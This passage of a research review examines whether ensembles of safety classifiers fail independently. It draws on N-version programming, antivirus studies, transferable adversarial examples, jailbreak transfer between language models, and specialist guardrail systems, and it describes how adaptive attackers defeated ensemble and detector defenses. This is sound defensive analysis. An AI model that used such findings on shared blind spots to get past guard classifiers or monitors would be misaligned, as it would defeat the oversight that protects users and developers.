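In Knight and Leveson's 1986 data, a majority vote among three programs failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, about a seventeenth of the rate for a single program. The individual failure rates imply that three independent programs would have failed on only about 0.0001% of inputs. In the NASA data, voting cut the rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. These gains are large, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that redundancy was useless. But aviation regulators want critical systems to fail less than once in a billion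 hours, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

### Antivirus engines on the same malware

Antivirus engines are closer to safety classifiers, since they too label inputs as harmful or harmless and any one of them can raise the alarm. *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) tested 32 engines on malware that had attacked decoy computers, so the samples were known to be malware regardless of any engine's verdict. Each day for up to 30 days, the online service VirusTotal scanned each sample using the part of each engine that looks for known patterns. Bishop and colleagues dropped the six engines that missed more than 10% of submissions, to avoid exaggerating the benefit of combining the rest.

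*Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (Cukier, Gashi and colleagues, 2013) repeated the study with newer malware and dropped seven engines for the same reason. The table compares the two studies, with miss rates calculated over daily submissions.

| | 2008 malware | 2012 malware |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,599 | 922 |
| Engines in the comparison | 26 | 35 |
| Miss rate of the best single engine | 0.027% | 0.005% |
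| Pairs of engines that missed nothing | 25% | under 12% |
| Triples that missed nothing | 52% | under 24% |
| Most engines to miss one sample on the same day | 14 | 31 |

In both studies, every engine missed at least one sample, but each sample was caught by at least one engine. Many pairs of engines caught every sample, which is good evidence that a second engine can help.

In the 2011 study, some combinations of antivirus engines missed the same submissions more often than independence would predict. Each of the 26 engines missed less than 10% of submissions, so any three with independent misses would jointly miss less than 0.1%. However, 324 of the 2,600 possible triples jointly missed at least 0.1%. One combination of ten engines also jointly missed at least 0.1%, although independence would predict less than one miss in ten billion submissions.

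In the second study, the best engines were better than those of 2008, but the share of perfect pairs fell by half. A few hard samples can cause such a drop. A single sample that 31 of 35 engines miss prevents 78% of all pairs and 69% of all triples from being perfect. The share of perfect combinations therefore depends heavily on the hardest sample in the collection and does not measure the detection rate.

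Both studies found that using several engines also shortens the time new malware goes undetected, because the user is exposed only until the first vendor responds. But updates can make an engine worse. In the 2012 data, one engine stopped detecting 139 samples it had previously caught. A count of joint misses therefore goes out of date as developers change their detectors.

This evidence has two serious limits. First, neither study measured false alarms, so an engine that flagged every file would have made every combination that included it look perfect. Cukier and colleagues also tested stricter rules. For 90% of combinations to catch everything, each combination needed 14 or 15 engines if one flag was enough, but 20 or 21 if two engines had to agree. They had no harmless files, so they couldn't measure how many false alarms the stricter rule would prevent. Second, VirusTotal shares the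 samples it receives with all the vendors, which improves detection but may also make the engines more alike.

### Programs written by language models

Language models have made the 1986 experiment easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs. Each of 23 models attempted the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 screening tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

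Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, whereas independence predicts 115. This excess is smaller than the tenfold excess of 1986, but the count treats an input on which two programs fail the same as one on which eighteen fail. The 21 imperfect programs form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The programs had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but many calculated the circle passing through all three, which can be larger. Changing the model, the agent software or the programming language did not reliably prevent this mistake.

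A majority vote among three programs reduced the mean number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues call their results "the strongest evidence to date" that the method is useful with coding agents, but the mean is misleading because one bad program caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, the mean for single programs would have been about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that program. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake. The published counts imply that about 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and nearly a third of all triples contained at least two of those programs. If failures had been independent, the average triple would have failed less than once in a million inputs.

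Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. They discarded programs that failed basic tests. The average program solved its problem completely 88% of the time. Majority voting among five programs raised this to 91%, an improvement 44% as large as independent failures would have allowed.

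Five programs from the same model achieved only 24% of the possible gain, compared with 44% for programs from different models. Varying the language helped somewhat, but varying the prompt hardly helped. This suggests that safety classifiers built by giving one model different instructions are likely to be less independent than classifiers built from different models, although contest problems are very different from harmful requests.

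No combination of models beat the best single model. The strongest pair reached 97%, while one of its members reached 98% alone. Under majority voting, weaker models can overrule a stronger one.

Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, yet most had the same underlying flaw. Low overlap in failures on a test set may therefore make programs look more different than they are. The absolute figures will soon be out of date because the study left out the largest models of its time, but the comparison between one model and several will probably stay valid for longer.

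In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) warns that buying models from different vendors doesn't guarantee independence, because the vendors may train on much of the same data. To check whether a model shares blind spots with another model whose work it reviews, Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on that model's flaws by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. A ratio above 1 means that the two models share blind spots. Ghanem also hypothesizes, without testing it, that models from one family would fail together when they write, defend and attack the same software.

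### From redundant programs to safety classifiers

The finding most likely to apply to safety classifiers is that some inputs are hard for nearly every detector, so adding a second detector helps less than multiplying the individual failure rates would predict. The size of the effect will not carry over, because joint failures can exceed that prediction by a larger factor when individual failures are as rare as they were in Knight and Leveson's programs.

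The programs in these experiments all had the same task, as did the antivirus engines, so they resemble several generalists more than a set of specialists. The results therefore provide little evidence about attacks outside every specialist's area, and they may underestimate the benefit of deliberate specialization. Littlewood and Strigini mention an experiment in which different procedures for finding software faults overlapped less than they would have if they were independent. Finding faults is a detection task, so this result is somewhat encouraging for designers of specialized classifiers.

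The source of the inputs is the hardest part of these experiments to apply to safety classifiers. Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random, and the antivirus studies used fixed collections of malware. The malware writers may well have tried to evade detection, but they could not change a sample after seeing how these engines responded.

A second defense may take an attacker extra work to defeat if it differs from the first. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the usual objection to redundancy in security, that someone who can defeat one defense can easily defeat a second copy of it, which is persuasive for identical copies. They suggest measuring the time until the first successful intrusion, which would reflect any extra work. By that measure, the rarity of the 419 inputs that defeated 18 programs at once would matter less than how quickly someone looking for them could find one.

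## Image-classifier experiments: transferable adversarial examples and ensembles of specialists

Unlike the experiments on software and antivirus engines, research on image classifiers shows how an ensemble performs against someone trying to defeat it. Since 2013 researchers have searched for images that several classifiers get wrong at once.

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a neural network mislabel an image, and succeeded on every image they tried. Random changes are far less effective. Noise that made handwritten digits hardly readable still left a classifier right about half the time, while changes found by the search, about a sixteenth of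 that size, made it wrong every time.

Szegedy and colleagues then tested whether these weaknesses were specific to a single training run. They split 60,000 training digits in half, then trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other. The table shows how often digits altered to fool one network also fooled another.

| Size of the change (brightness runs from 0 to 1) | Second network trained on the same half | Second network trained on the other half | Random noise of the same size |
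|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.06, just enough to fool the first network | 6% and 26% | 5–8% | 2–3% |
| Enlarged to 0.1 | 96% and 98% | 22–50% | 3% |

Networks with no training images in common still shared weaknesses that random noise almost never exposes. The first row also shows that a low transfer rate can be misleading. The smallest change that fools one network is often just too small to fool another, and a slightly larger change may fool both.

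Szegedy and colleagues suggested, without proving it, that adversarial examples are so rare that they hardly ever appear in a test set, yet lie close to almost every ordinary image. If so, a set of classifiers could have a joint miss rate near zero on test data, and an attacker could still change almost any input slightly so that all of them miss it.

### Why one change fools several classifiers

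One explanation for why adversarial examples transfer is that different models have nearby decision boundaries, the places in the space of possible inputs where a classifier's label changes. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distance between these boundaries. They trained two simple statistical classifiers and a neural network on the same task, either reading digits or detecting malware. From a test input, they moved in a straight line toward an adversarial example, toward an ordinary input of another class, or in a random direction, and recorded where each model changed its answer. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to either one. A change that goes slightly past the first boundary will therefore usually cross the second.

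They also counted the perpendicular directions in which a change to the input would fool a network. For two small networks of the simplest kind, an average of 44 directions fooled the first and 25 fooled both. For two convolutional networks, which are designed for images, the averages were 15 and 2. The number of shared directions matters because a defender who blocks one of them leaves an attacker the others.

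Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that transfer depends only on where the two models' decision boundaries lie relative to the altered image. This is nearly a definition, and it doesn't explain why separately trained models put their boundaries in similar places. It also doesn't help much with prediction. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites Katzir and Elovici's finding that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular example will fool an unseen model.

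*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposed a reason why the same adversarial examples fool different classifiers. Images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. People don't notice these fragile features, but ordinary training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the label. Classifiers built by different teams can therefore rely on the same fragile feature even if they have only the task in common.

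Their main experiment tested whether adversarial changes contain real information about the labels. They altered each training image slightly so that a standard network put it in a different class, then relabeled the image with that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong. They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. With ten classes, guessing would get 10% right. The new network got 63.3% right when the wrong labels were random, and 43.7% when all images of one class received the same wrong label. The lower score is more convincing because the features a person would use consistently point to the wrong answer there.

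To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabeled images. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by adversarial examples made for the original network, as expected if the explanation is right, although five designs is a small sample. The explanation does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not exploit fragile features, and those did not transfer.

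Shared training data is a third explanation. In the digit experiment, two networks of different sizes trained on the same half of the data shared nearly all their weaknesses to the larger changes, while two networks of the same size trained on different halves shared 27% to 43%. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) ran a much larger test in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 detectors of faked face images, combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (the general training a network receives before its particular task) and five sets of fakes. They then altered 2,000 fake images to get past each detector in turn and tested the altered images on all the others. The table shows how many percentage points more often an altered fake fooled another detector when the two detectors had something in common. The second attack produces changes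 that still work after small rotations, shifts and noise.

| What the two detectors share | Standard attack | Attack robust to small shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | +22 | +13 |
| Pretraining | +9 | +21 |
| Fakes in the training data | +3 | +19 |
| Broad family of network design | +4 | +7 |

Every kind of similarity between classifiers made adversarial examples more likely to transfer, but which kind mattered most depended on the attack. A defender who tested only with the first attack would conclude that using different network designs matters most and that training data hardly matters. Testing only with the second attack would lead to the opposite conclusion.

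A network usually represents more concepts than its layers have dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and a change aimed at one also affects others. Newer work suggests that this overlap, called superposition, can cause adversarial examples. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small artificial networks in which they could control the overlap. As the networks' arrangements of concepts became more alike, transfer of adversarial examples between them rose from 5% to 98%. Correlations in the training data influence the arrangement, which would explain why models trained on similar data share weaknesses. Stevinson and colleagues call superposition sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes from experiments on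 toy models and one standard image network that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples.

These explanations fit together fairly well. Similar data leads networks to learn similar features, which put their boundaries in similar places, so a change that crosses one boundary also crosses the other. But transfer is not inevitable. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a version of the digit data on which adversarial examples do not transfer between two kinds of simple classifier, even though an attacker can fool each of them directly. In principle, then, an ensemble's classifiers could each be vulnerable to different attacks, but it is unclear whether anyone can build such an ensemble for a real task.

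Making each classifier more robust does not automatically make the ensemble more robust. The usual method is adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data. Tramèr and colleagues found that it moved a digit classifier's decision boundary only slightly. The average distance to an undefended network's boundary grew from 0.32 to 0.63, far too little to stop attacks that could change an image by 5. Methods have since improved, but *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that, across 36 image models, adversarial examples generated on adversarially trained models transferred significantly better than those generated on standard models. Adversarially training one member of an ensemble might therefore help an attacker find inputs that also fool the others.

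### Does the same hold between language models?

Text jailbreaks often work on several language models, but in two studies of models that accept both images and text, jailbreaks hidden in images did not transfer. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to where the attack acts. Changes to the input can transfer because models trained on similar data respond to inputs in similar ways. Changes to a model's internal representations generally do not, because two models can give the same answers while using different internal coordinates. They argue that an image acts more like a change to the internal representations of these models than like a change to the input.

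The proof considers two networks that compute exactly the same function. The first network's output is w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of input x and w is a list of weights. The second network applies the same rotation to both the representation and the weights, so any change to x affects both outputs equally. But when a change is made directly to the representation, and chosen to do the most damage to the first network, its average effect on the second is only about √(2/πH) as large, where H is the number of dimensions and the rotation is random. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1%. Experiments with image classifiers and language models agreed with the proof, except that attacks on the representation did transfer between models whose representations already lined up.

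This is less reassuring about probes than it may seem, because an outside attacker can change only the text, which determines the activations. An attack on a probe is therefore still an attack on the input, the kind that can transfer.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 open language models on 10,329 jailbreak prompts. They measured how similar two models were by checking, with only harmless prompts, whether both models represented the same prompts as close to one another. Jailbreaks that worked strongly on one model were more likely to work on models similar to it. No pair of very similar models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so low similarity does not guarantee that two models have separate weaknesses.

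Angell and colleagues also showed that similarity between models causes them to share jailbreaks. When they trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions unrelated to safety, the two became more similar internally and shared more jailbreaks. They take this as a reason to rely on external classifiers instead of trained refusals. But many external classifiers are language models too, and developers often train them on labels or examples that another model produced. If the finding extends to these classifiers, this practice could give them common weaknesses.

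### Specialists built from the mistakes that attacks cause

The closest precedent for an ensemble of specialized safety classifiers comes from Abbasi and Gagné (2017), *Robustness to Adversarial Examples Through an Ensemble of Specialists*. They noticed that when an attack changes the label of an image, the new label is usually one of a few wrong answers that depend on what the image shows.

They used this pattern to decide what each specialist should learn. For each of ten classes, they collected 500 adversarial examples and split the ten labels into two groups, one with the wrong answers that accounted for at least 80% of the mistakes and one with the remaining labels. They trained a specialist on each group, using only images of the classes in it. This gave 20 specialists, and they added one generalist trained on all ten classes.

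The design separates each class from the classes it is most often mistaken for. A specialist trained on the true class but not on the usual wrong one cannot give that wrong answer, so an attack should make the networks disagree. Every sorting puts each class in one of its two groups, so ten specialists and the generalist can vote for it. If all 11 do, the ensemble accepts the answer with high confidence. Otherwise it averages the outputs of all 21 networks. No class then has more than ten votes, so its average confidence can hardly exceed 10/21, or about 48%. A system that rejects any answer with less than 50% confidence will therefore reject nearly every input on which the networks disagree.

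These specialists divide the work by what an image shows, not by type of attack or harm, but the reasoning is the same as in Littlewood and Strigini's tailored diversity, in which each layer is strongest where the others are weakest. In the first results, compared with a single network and with an ensemble of five generalists, the specialists gave much lower confidence to most adversarial examples they misclassified. They needed no training on adversarial examples to do this, though they were also less confident about some ordinary photographs.

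Abbasi and Gagné made all the adversarial examples in this test against a network outside the ensemble. The test therefore measured how well attacks transferred to the ensemble when the attacker did not know about the defense.

### An attacker who knows about the ensemble

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, repeated the test with an adaptive attacker who had full access to every network. They said the specialist design assumes that an attacker cannot fool all the specialists and the generalist at the same time. For each of about 100 handwritten digits, they picked a wrong answer at random and looked for a small change to the image that would make every network that could vote for that answer do so.

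The attacks succeeded on every digit, and the ensemble accepted all the altered images with the highest confidence it could give. The changes averaged 2.50 in size, 81% more than an undefended network required, but He and colleagues still judged them small. The true increase may be less than 81%, because their figure for the undefended network, 1.38, appears to come from attacks aimed at producing any wrong answer, which is easier than producing a particular one.

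The ensemble did worst on the confusions its specialists were designed to prevent. In 33 cases, the randomly chosen wrong answer was one of the usual mistakes for that digit, and these images needed an average change of only 1.86 to fool the ensemble.

He and colleagues also tested a defense that comes closer to specialists for different attack types. Feature squeezing runs a classifier on the original image and on two simplified copies, and raises an alarm if the answers differ too much. One copy has fewer colors, which removes small changes spread over many pixels. The other is smoothed, which removes large changes to a few pixels. Its inventors reported 99.74% accuracy in telling altered digits from ordinary ones, using attacks that did not take the defense into account. He and colleagues used attacks that did, and got past it on every image. On digits, the combination needed changes 23%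 larger than color reduction alone did, but on photographs it needed smaller ones (0.60 against 0.95). A combination can be weaker than one of its parts because the rule that combines them gives the attacker a new target, and here the attacker only had to make the three answers similar.

Finally, He and colleagues used an any-flag rule to combine three adversarial-example detectors that different groups had designed independently. One detector uses the image, another uses the inner layers of the protected network, much as a probe does, and the third uses the network's last hidden layer. A successful attack required a change of 0.11 against an unprotected network and 0.18 against the network with all three detectors. The second change was about 60% larger, but a person still could not see it.

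To find out why the combination helped so little, they made adversarial examples against each detector separately and tested them on the other two. The table names each detector after its first author.

| Examples made against | Also fool Gong's detector | Also fool Metzen's detector | Also fool Feinman's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's (reads the image) | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's (reads inner layers) | 51% | – | 92% |
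| Feinman's (reads last hidden layer) | 21% | 18% | – |

Transfer among the three detectors is far from symmetric. Adversarial examples that fool Gong's or Metzen's detector nearly always fool Feinman's too, but examples made against Feinman's usually fail on the other two. Adding Feinman's detector therefore does almost nothing to stop an attacker who can already fool one of the others. High transfer can mean that the second detector is weak, rather than that the two share a particular flaw.

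An attacker can defeat several detectors together even when attacks on one seldom transfer to another. He and colleagues defeated all three detectors together, although an example made against one fooled another only 18% of the time. A low transfer rate means that an attack on one detector seldom fools another by luck, but some inputs may still fool both, and an attacker who targets both from the start can search for them.

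The experiment was limited to small images, about 100 per test, and to an attacker with complete knowledge of the networks, which an outsider attacking a commercial system would lack. Combining defenses did make attacks somewhat harder. The evidence supports He and colleagues' conclusion that combining weak defenses does not make a strong one, but it leaves open what happens when the individual defenses are strong.

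### The reply in 2020

Three years later, Abbasi and Gagné defended the idea more fully with two co-authors in *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues, 2020). They gave the attacker full access and compared the specialists with a single network and with five generalists. They counted an attack as successful only if the system accepted the wrong answer. The table gives the range over three attack methods.

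| Attack success rate | Single network | Five generalists | Specialists and generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 66–90% | 49–72% | 14–45% |
| Photographs | 81–94% | 14–46% | 7–34% |

The specialists did best throughout, but the attacks took only two or ten steps, and attacks that short may fail because they stop too early. He et al. had used a more thorough search, and the reply did not repeat that test with full access. The comparison with generalists also favors the specialists, whose ensemble had up to 21 networks while the generalists' had five. On photographs, five generalists achieved most of the improvement, and a fairer comparison might have eliminated the specialists' remaining advantage. The specialists also rejected or misclassified 21% of ordinary photographs, compared with 12% for the single network.

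Abbasi and colleagues also tried the stronger attack with an attacker who knew the ensemble's design but not its parameters, and who prepared examples on another ensemble of the same kind. Of 100 altered digits, the specialists rejected 74 and accepted 26. In some of the 26, the change was large enough to mislead a person too. Keeping the parameters secret therefore helped considerably, but a persistent attacker would still have good odds, since about a quarter of the prepared examples got through.

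The reply also argues that specialists are hard to fool together. For any true class and its usual wrong answer, at least one specialist trained on the true class was not trained on the wrong answer, so the specialists trained on the true class cannot all be fooled into giving it. That is correct, but the voting rule does not require them all to give it. An answer wins when every network *trained on that answer* votes for it, and a specialist that was not trained on it has no vote. The attacker has to fool 11 networks, which do not include the specialists the argument relies on.

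### Training classifiers to have different weaknesses

Other researchers tried to make the members of an ensemble different by changing how they train. A simple calculation shows how much this could achieve. Suppose that near a given image two classifiers respond to changes in a roughly straight-line way, and that a change of size d is enough to fool either one. Each has a direction in which it is most sensitive, and θ is the angle between these two directions. The smallest change that fools both is then

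d / cos(θ/2)

If the directions coincide, a change of size d fools both classifiers. At a right angle, fooling both takes a change of 1.41d, and at 120 degrees it takes 2d. The required change grows without limit only as the directions approach opposite, because a change that fools one classifier then makes the other more certain of the right answer.

If fooling one classifier takes a change of size d, the smallest change that fools n classifiers whose directions are all at right angles is d√n. Nine such classifiers would only triple the change an attacker needs, whereas multiplying nine miss rates of 10% gives one in a billion. Both calculations describe classifiers with unrelated weaknesses, but the first assumes that somebody is searching for an attack that works, and the second that attacks arrive at random. Real networks are not linear, so the d√n calculation is only a guide. It suggests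 that an ensemble becomes much harder to fool only when its classifiers' weaknesses conflict rather than merely differ, so that a change that helps fool one classifier makes another harder to fool.

Researchers proposed four well-known methods between 2019 and 2021:

- ADP, from Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, rewards members for agreeing on the right answer while spreading their remaining probability over different wrong ones.
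- GAL, from Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalizes pairs of members that are most sensitive in similar directions, which amounts to increasing θ. Abbasi and colleagues object that comparing every pair on every training image makes training slow.
- *DVERGE* (2020) builds on the idea of fragile features. It finds the ones that each member relies on and trains the other members to resist them.
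- *TRS* (2021) adds a requirement that each member's output change smoothly. Its theoretical analysis shows that different directions alone do not ensure low transfer. In a network whose sensitivity changes sharply from place to place, a direction measured at the original image says little about what happens a short distance away.

All four reported gains over earlier ensembles, but the evidence for the first soon weakened. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defenses they examined, including ADP. The original researchers had generally tried to test against adaptive attackers, but their attacks were too weak or targeted the wrong part of the defense.

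*DVERGE* reported its clearest gains against attacks prepared on other models, and these gains grew as the ensemble gained members. This helps against an outsider who can't examine the system, but resisting an attacker who targets the whole ensemble is a separate problem, for which *DVERGE* also combined its diversity training with adversarial training. The combination seems sensible, since diversity training reduces what the members have in common and adversarial training makes each one harder to fool.

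The pattern continued in 2024, when Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense that combines predictions from several layers of a network and several resolutions of the image. It withstood standard attacks well, but Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) soon removed most of its apparent robustness in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. They found that the way the defense combined its predictions had hidden its weaknesses from standard attacks without removing them. Ensembles are especially prone to this false reassurance, because their complexity can make the attacks used in testing fail as easily as real ones.

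### Specialists for different types of change

Adversarial training usually prepares a classifier for one type of change to an image, such as a tiny adjustment to every pixel, a large adjustment to a few pixels, or a slight rotation. Safety specialists divide their work by type of attack, and these types of change are a closer match for that division than digits are.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that, in a simple statistical model, a classifier must give up some resistance to one type of adversarial perturbation to gain resistance to another. Experiments on images of digits and photographs showed the same trade-off. Training against one type sometimes made a classifier more vulnerable to others, and no classifier trained against several types resisted each one as well as a classifier trained against that type alone. On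 digits, a classifier trained against three types kept only about 50% accuracy under attack.

This is the image literature's best argument for specialists, because it shows that a generalist can perform noticeably worse because of its breadth. Mo and colleagues give a similar reason for RouteGuard's specialists. But attackers aren't limited to a defender's categories, and Tramèr and Boneh also tested changes that combined two types. These mixtures caused more errors than the pure types, even in classifiers trained on every type in the mixture.

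Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Type Categorization for Multiple Adversarial Perturbation Robustness*, built the system that this trade-off seems to require. One network identifies the type of change, and a second network specialized for that type classifies the image. On digits and photographs, the system beat earlier methods by more than five percentage points when the attacker could use any of three types.

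An attacker could try to mislead a router of this sort into sending an image to the wrong specialist, but Maini and colleagues argue that this requires weakening the attack. A strong change of one type carries recognizable signs of that type, so the router sends the image to the specialist best able to resist it. Hiding those signs makes the change weaker, and then even the wrong specialist may resist it. The researchers prove this for a simplified task.

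The dilemma arises only if what makes a change effective also makes it recognizable. This is plausible for small changes to pixels, where mathematical limits define each type of change. Categories of jailbreak or harm have no such definitions, and a request may be able to obtain malware without looking like a request for malware. The result is therefore encouraging for routing in general but weak evidence that a router for text would be protected in the same way.

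### Specialized deepfake detectors in 2026

Mamede and colleagues trained 60 detectors for their deepfake study. Of these, 48 were specialists, each trained on only one family of fakes: swapped faces, faces given someone else's expressions, entirely synthetic faces, or edited faces. The other 12 were trained on all four families.

In their own fields, the specialists rated a random fake image as more suspicious than a random real one 93% of the time on average. On a mixture of all four families, the average for all 60 detectors was only 75% even without an attack, which is normal when specialists' fields don't overlap.

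The detectors share more weaknesses under attack than the average success rates suggest. On average, a fake altered to pass one detector got past another 7% of the time with the standard attack and 20% with the other. These averages cover all the detectors that an attacker might have used for preparation, including many that were poor guides to the target. Mamede and colleagues therefore also counted how many fakes could get past a target in at least one of their altered versions. The share was 64% when they excluded versions made against detectors that had the target's network design or had trained on all of its fakes, and 96% with no exclusions.

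The 64% figure for a specialist is based on the best of 60 altered versions of each image. An attacker who couldn't test the versions on the target wouldn't know which one to use, so Mamede and colleagues call the figure an upper bound. It also covers only one target at a time. Under an any-flag rule, a single version would have to get past every detector, which is harder.

Even after the exclusions, the detectors could still share their pretraining, which raised transfer by 9 points with one attack and 21 with the other in the matched comparisons. Shared pretraining may therefore account for some of the 64%. Guard models also begin as pretrained language models, so two specialists that developers fine-tune from the same model share its pretraining even if they cover entirely different harms.

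## Guardrails built from specialists, and attacks that fit none of their categories

Developers of language-model guardrails have also tried Abbasi and Gagné's idea of dividing the work among the members of an ensemble and combining their findings. Most report a gain over a single classifier, but their main results don't include a joint miss rate, so readers have to judge the gain from comparisons with individual members.

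### Sending each input to one member

*AutoJailbreak* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) presents a "mixture of defenders" specialized by type of attack. A language model first classifies each prompt as benign or malicious, and benign prompts go straight to the protected model. It then sorts the malicious prompts into those with adversarial suffixes (strings that an optimization program appends to a request) and those with deceptive wording. Each type has a specialist that rewrites the prompt in two ways, for example by correcting its spelling or summarizing it. The protected model answers both versions, a filter removes harmful answers, and another language model picks the best remaining answer.

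The table shows the share of jailbreaks that succeeded in five of their tests, which I have chosen to show the range of results.

| Attack and protected model | No defense | Best single rewriting method | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts refined by a language model, GPT-4 | 80% | 25% (analyzing intention) | 0% |
| Prompts refined by mutation, Qwen | 99% | 7% (summarizing) | 13% |
| Prompts refined by mutation, Mistral | 99% | 3% (summarizing) | 7% |
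| Fixed system prompts, Vicuna | 85% | 54% (summarizing) | 0.5% |
| Adversarial suffixes, Llama 2 | 100% | 0% (summarizing) | 0% |

The full system was more dependable than any single method. Summarizing did best in four of these tests but let through 59% of the attacks in the other one. However, the single methods apparently ran without the filter on answers, so some of the gain may come from the filter rather than from specialization. A specialist's methods were also not always the best against its own type of attack. Summarizing belongs to the specialist for deceptive wording, but it stopped every adversarial suffix, while the suffix specialist's two methods let through 4% and 25%. All 96 test requests were malicious, so the tests could not measure the false alarm rate.

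*AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) chooses among three guard models based on their past errors instead of the attack type. The models differ in their base language model and in how strictly they treat borderline cases. Each begins with a weight of 1. For every input, the system picks one model at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and uses that model's verdict. A reviewer (GPT-4 in the experiment) then supplies the right answer, and each model's weight shrinks according to its error.

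With K models and T inputs, the system's total error exceeds that of the best single model by at most a constant multiple of √(T log K). The excess per input shrinks toward zero as T grows, and in the experiment the system approached the best model's performance. But the bound guarantees only that the system will do about as well as the best model. An attack gets through whenever the chosen model misses it, even if the other two would have caught it.

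RouteGuard, the system from Mo and colleagues, routes inputs by type of harm. It barely beat a single fine-tuned generalist at telling safe inputs from unsafe ones, scoring 91.45 against 91.38 on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. RouteGuard had a clearer advantage in naming the type of harm, especially on data from sources it had not trained on, where it scored 53.1 and the best generalist scored 46.4.

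Some of its specialists did much better in their own fields than a generalist of the same size. The agent-safety specialist scored 94.4 against the generalist's 80.6, but the specialist in non-violent misconduct did slightly worse than the generalist (81.5 against 82.6). The specialists' advantage also depends on the router. When Mo and colleagues kept the same specialists but used four conventional routing methods, the F1 for detecting unsafe inputs fell to between 71 and 82.

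### Combining every member's verdict

Kang and Li (2024), in *R²-Guard*, use all the scores at once. Existing classifiers supply a score for each category of harm and an overall score for "unsafe". Logical rules such as "self-harm implies unsafe" connect them, and each rule has a weight, w. The system considers every combination of categories that could be present and treats combinations that obey the rules as more likely. If all the rules have this form and the same weight, the calculation reduces to

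final odds of "unsafe" = odds from the overall score × the product, over all categories, of 1 / (1 − p(1 − e^(−w)))

where p is a category's score. Suppose the overall score is 0.48, just under a limit of 0.5, and three categories each score 0.3. With w = 2, each category multiplies the odds by 1.35, which raises the final score to 0.69. In one of Kang and Li's own examples, the rules raise a score from 0.48 to 0.63.

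The R²-Guard paper reports tests on six benchmarks of harmful and harmless prompts, measuring how well the scores separate the two (at most 1). R²-Guard averaged 0.869, while the best single classifier averaged 0.776. Taking the highest score from any category, which works like flagging a prompt when any classifier flags it, averaged 0.816. On three of the six benchmarks, this highest-score method did worse than its best member alone, in one case by a wide margin (0.653 against 0.737). Adding members under such a rule can therefore make a guardrail worse at separating harmful from harmless prompts.

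The results on jailbreaks look even better but are harder to interpret, because the test contained only harmful prompts. With a limit of 0.5, R²-Guard flagged 98.7% of them on average, compared with 74.7% for the highest-score method and 61.9% for the best single classifier. When w is positive, every factor in the formula is at least 1, so category scores can raise the overall score but never lower it. At a fixed limit, the rules will therefore catch more attacks but may also block more harmless prompts.

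*HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) has three small language models vote on whether a response is harmful. The judges are generalists that differ in model family and size. Chen and colleagues compared all 20 possible trios from a pool of six judges with judges of a single kind. The mixed trios raised fewer false alarms for several of the five protected models.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often responses with zero, one, two or three votes were actually harmful. The rate rose with each vote. The rate for zero votes comes closest to measuring joint misses, because all three judges passed those responses. But it is a share of all the responses they passed, so it doesn't show what fraction of harmful responses all three missed. Chen and colleagues recommend the system for triage, not as a complete guardrail.

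### Better discrimination or more refusals?

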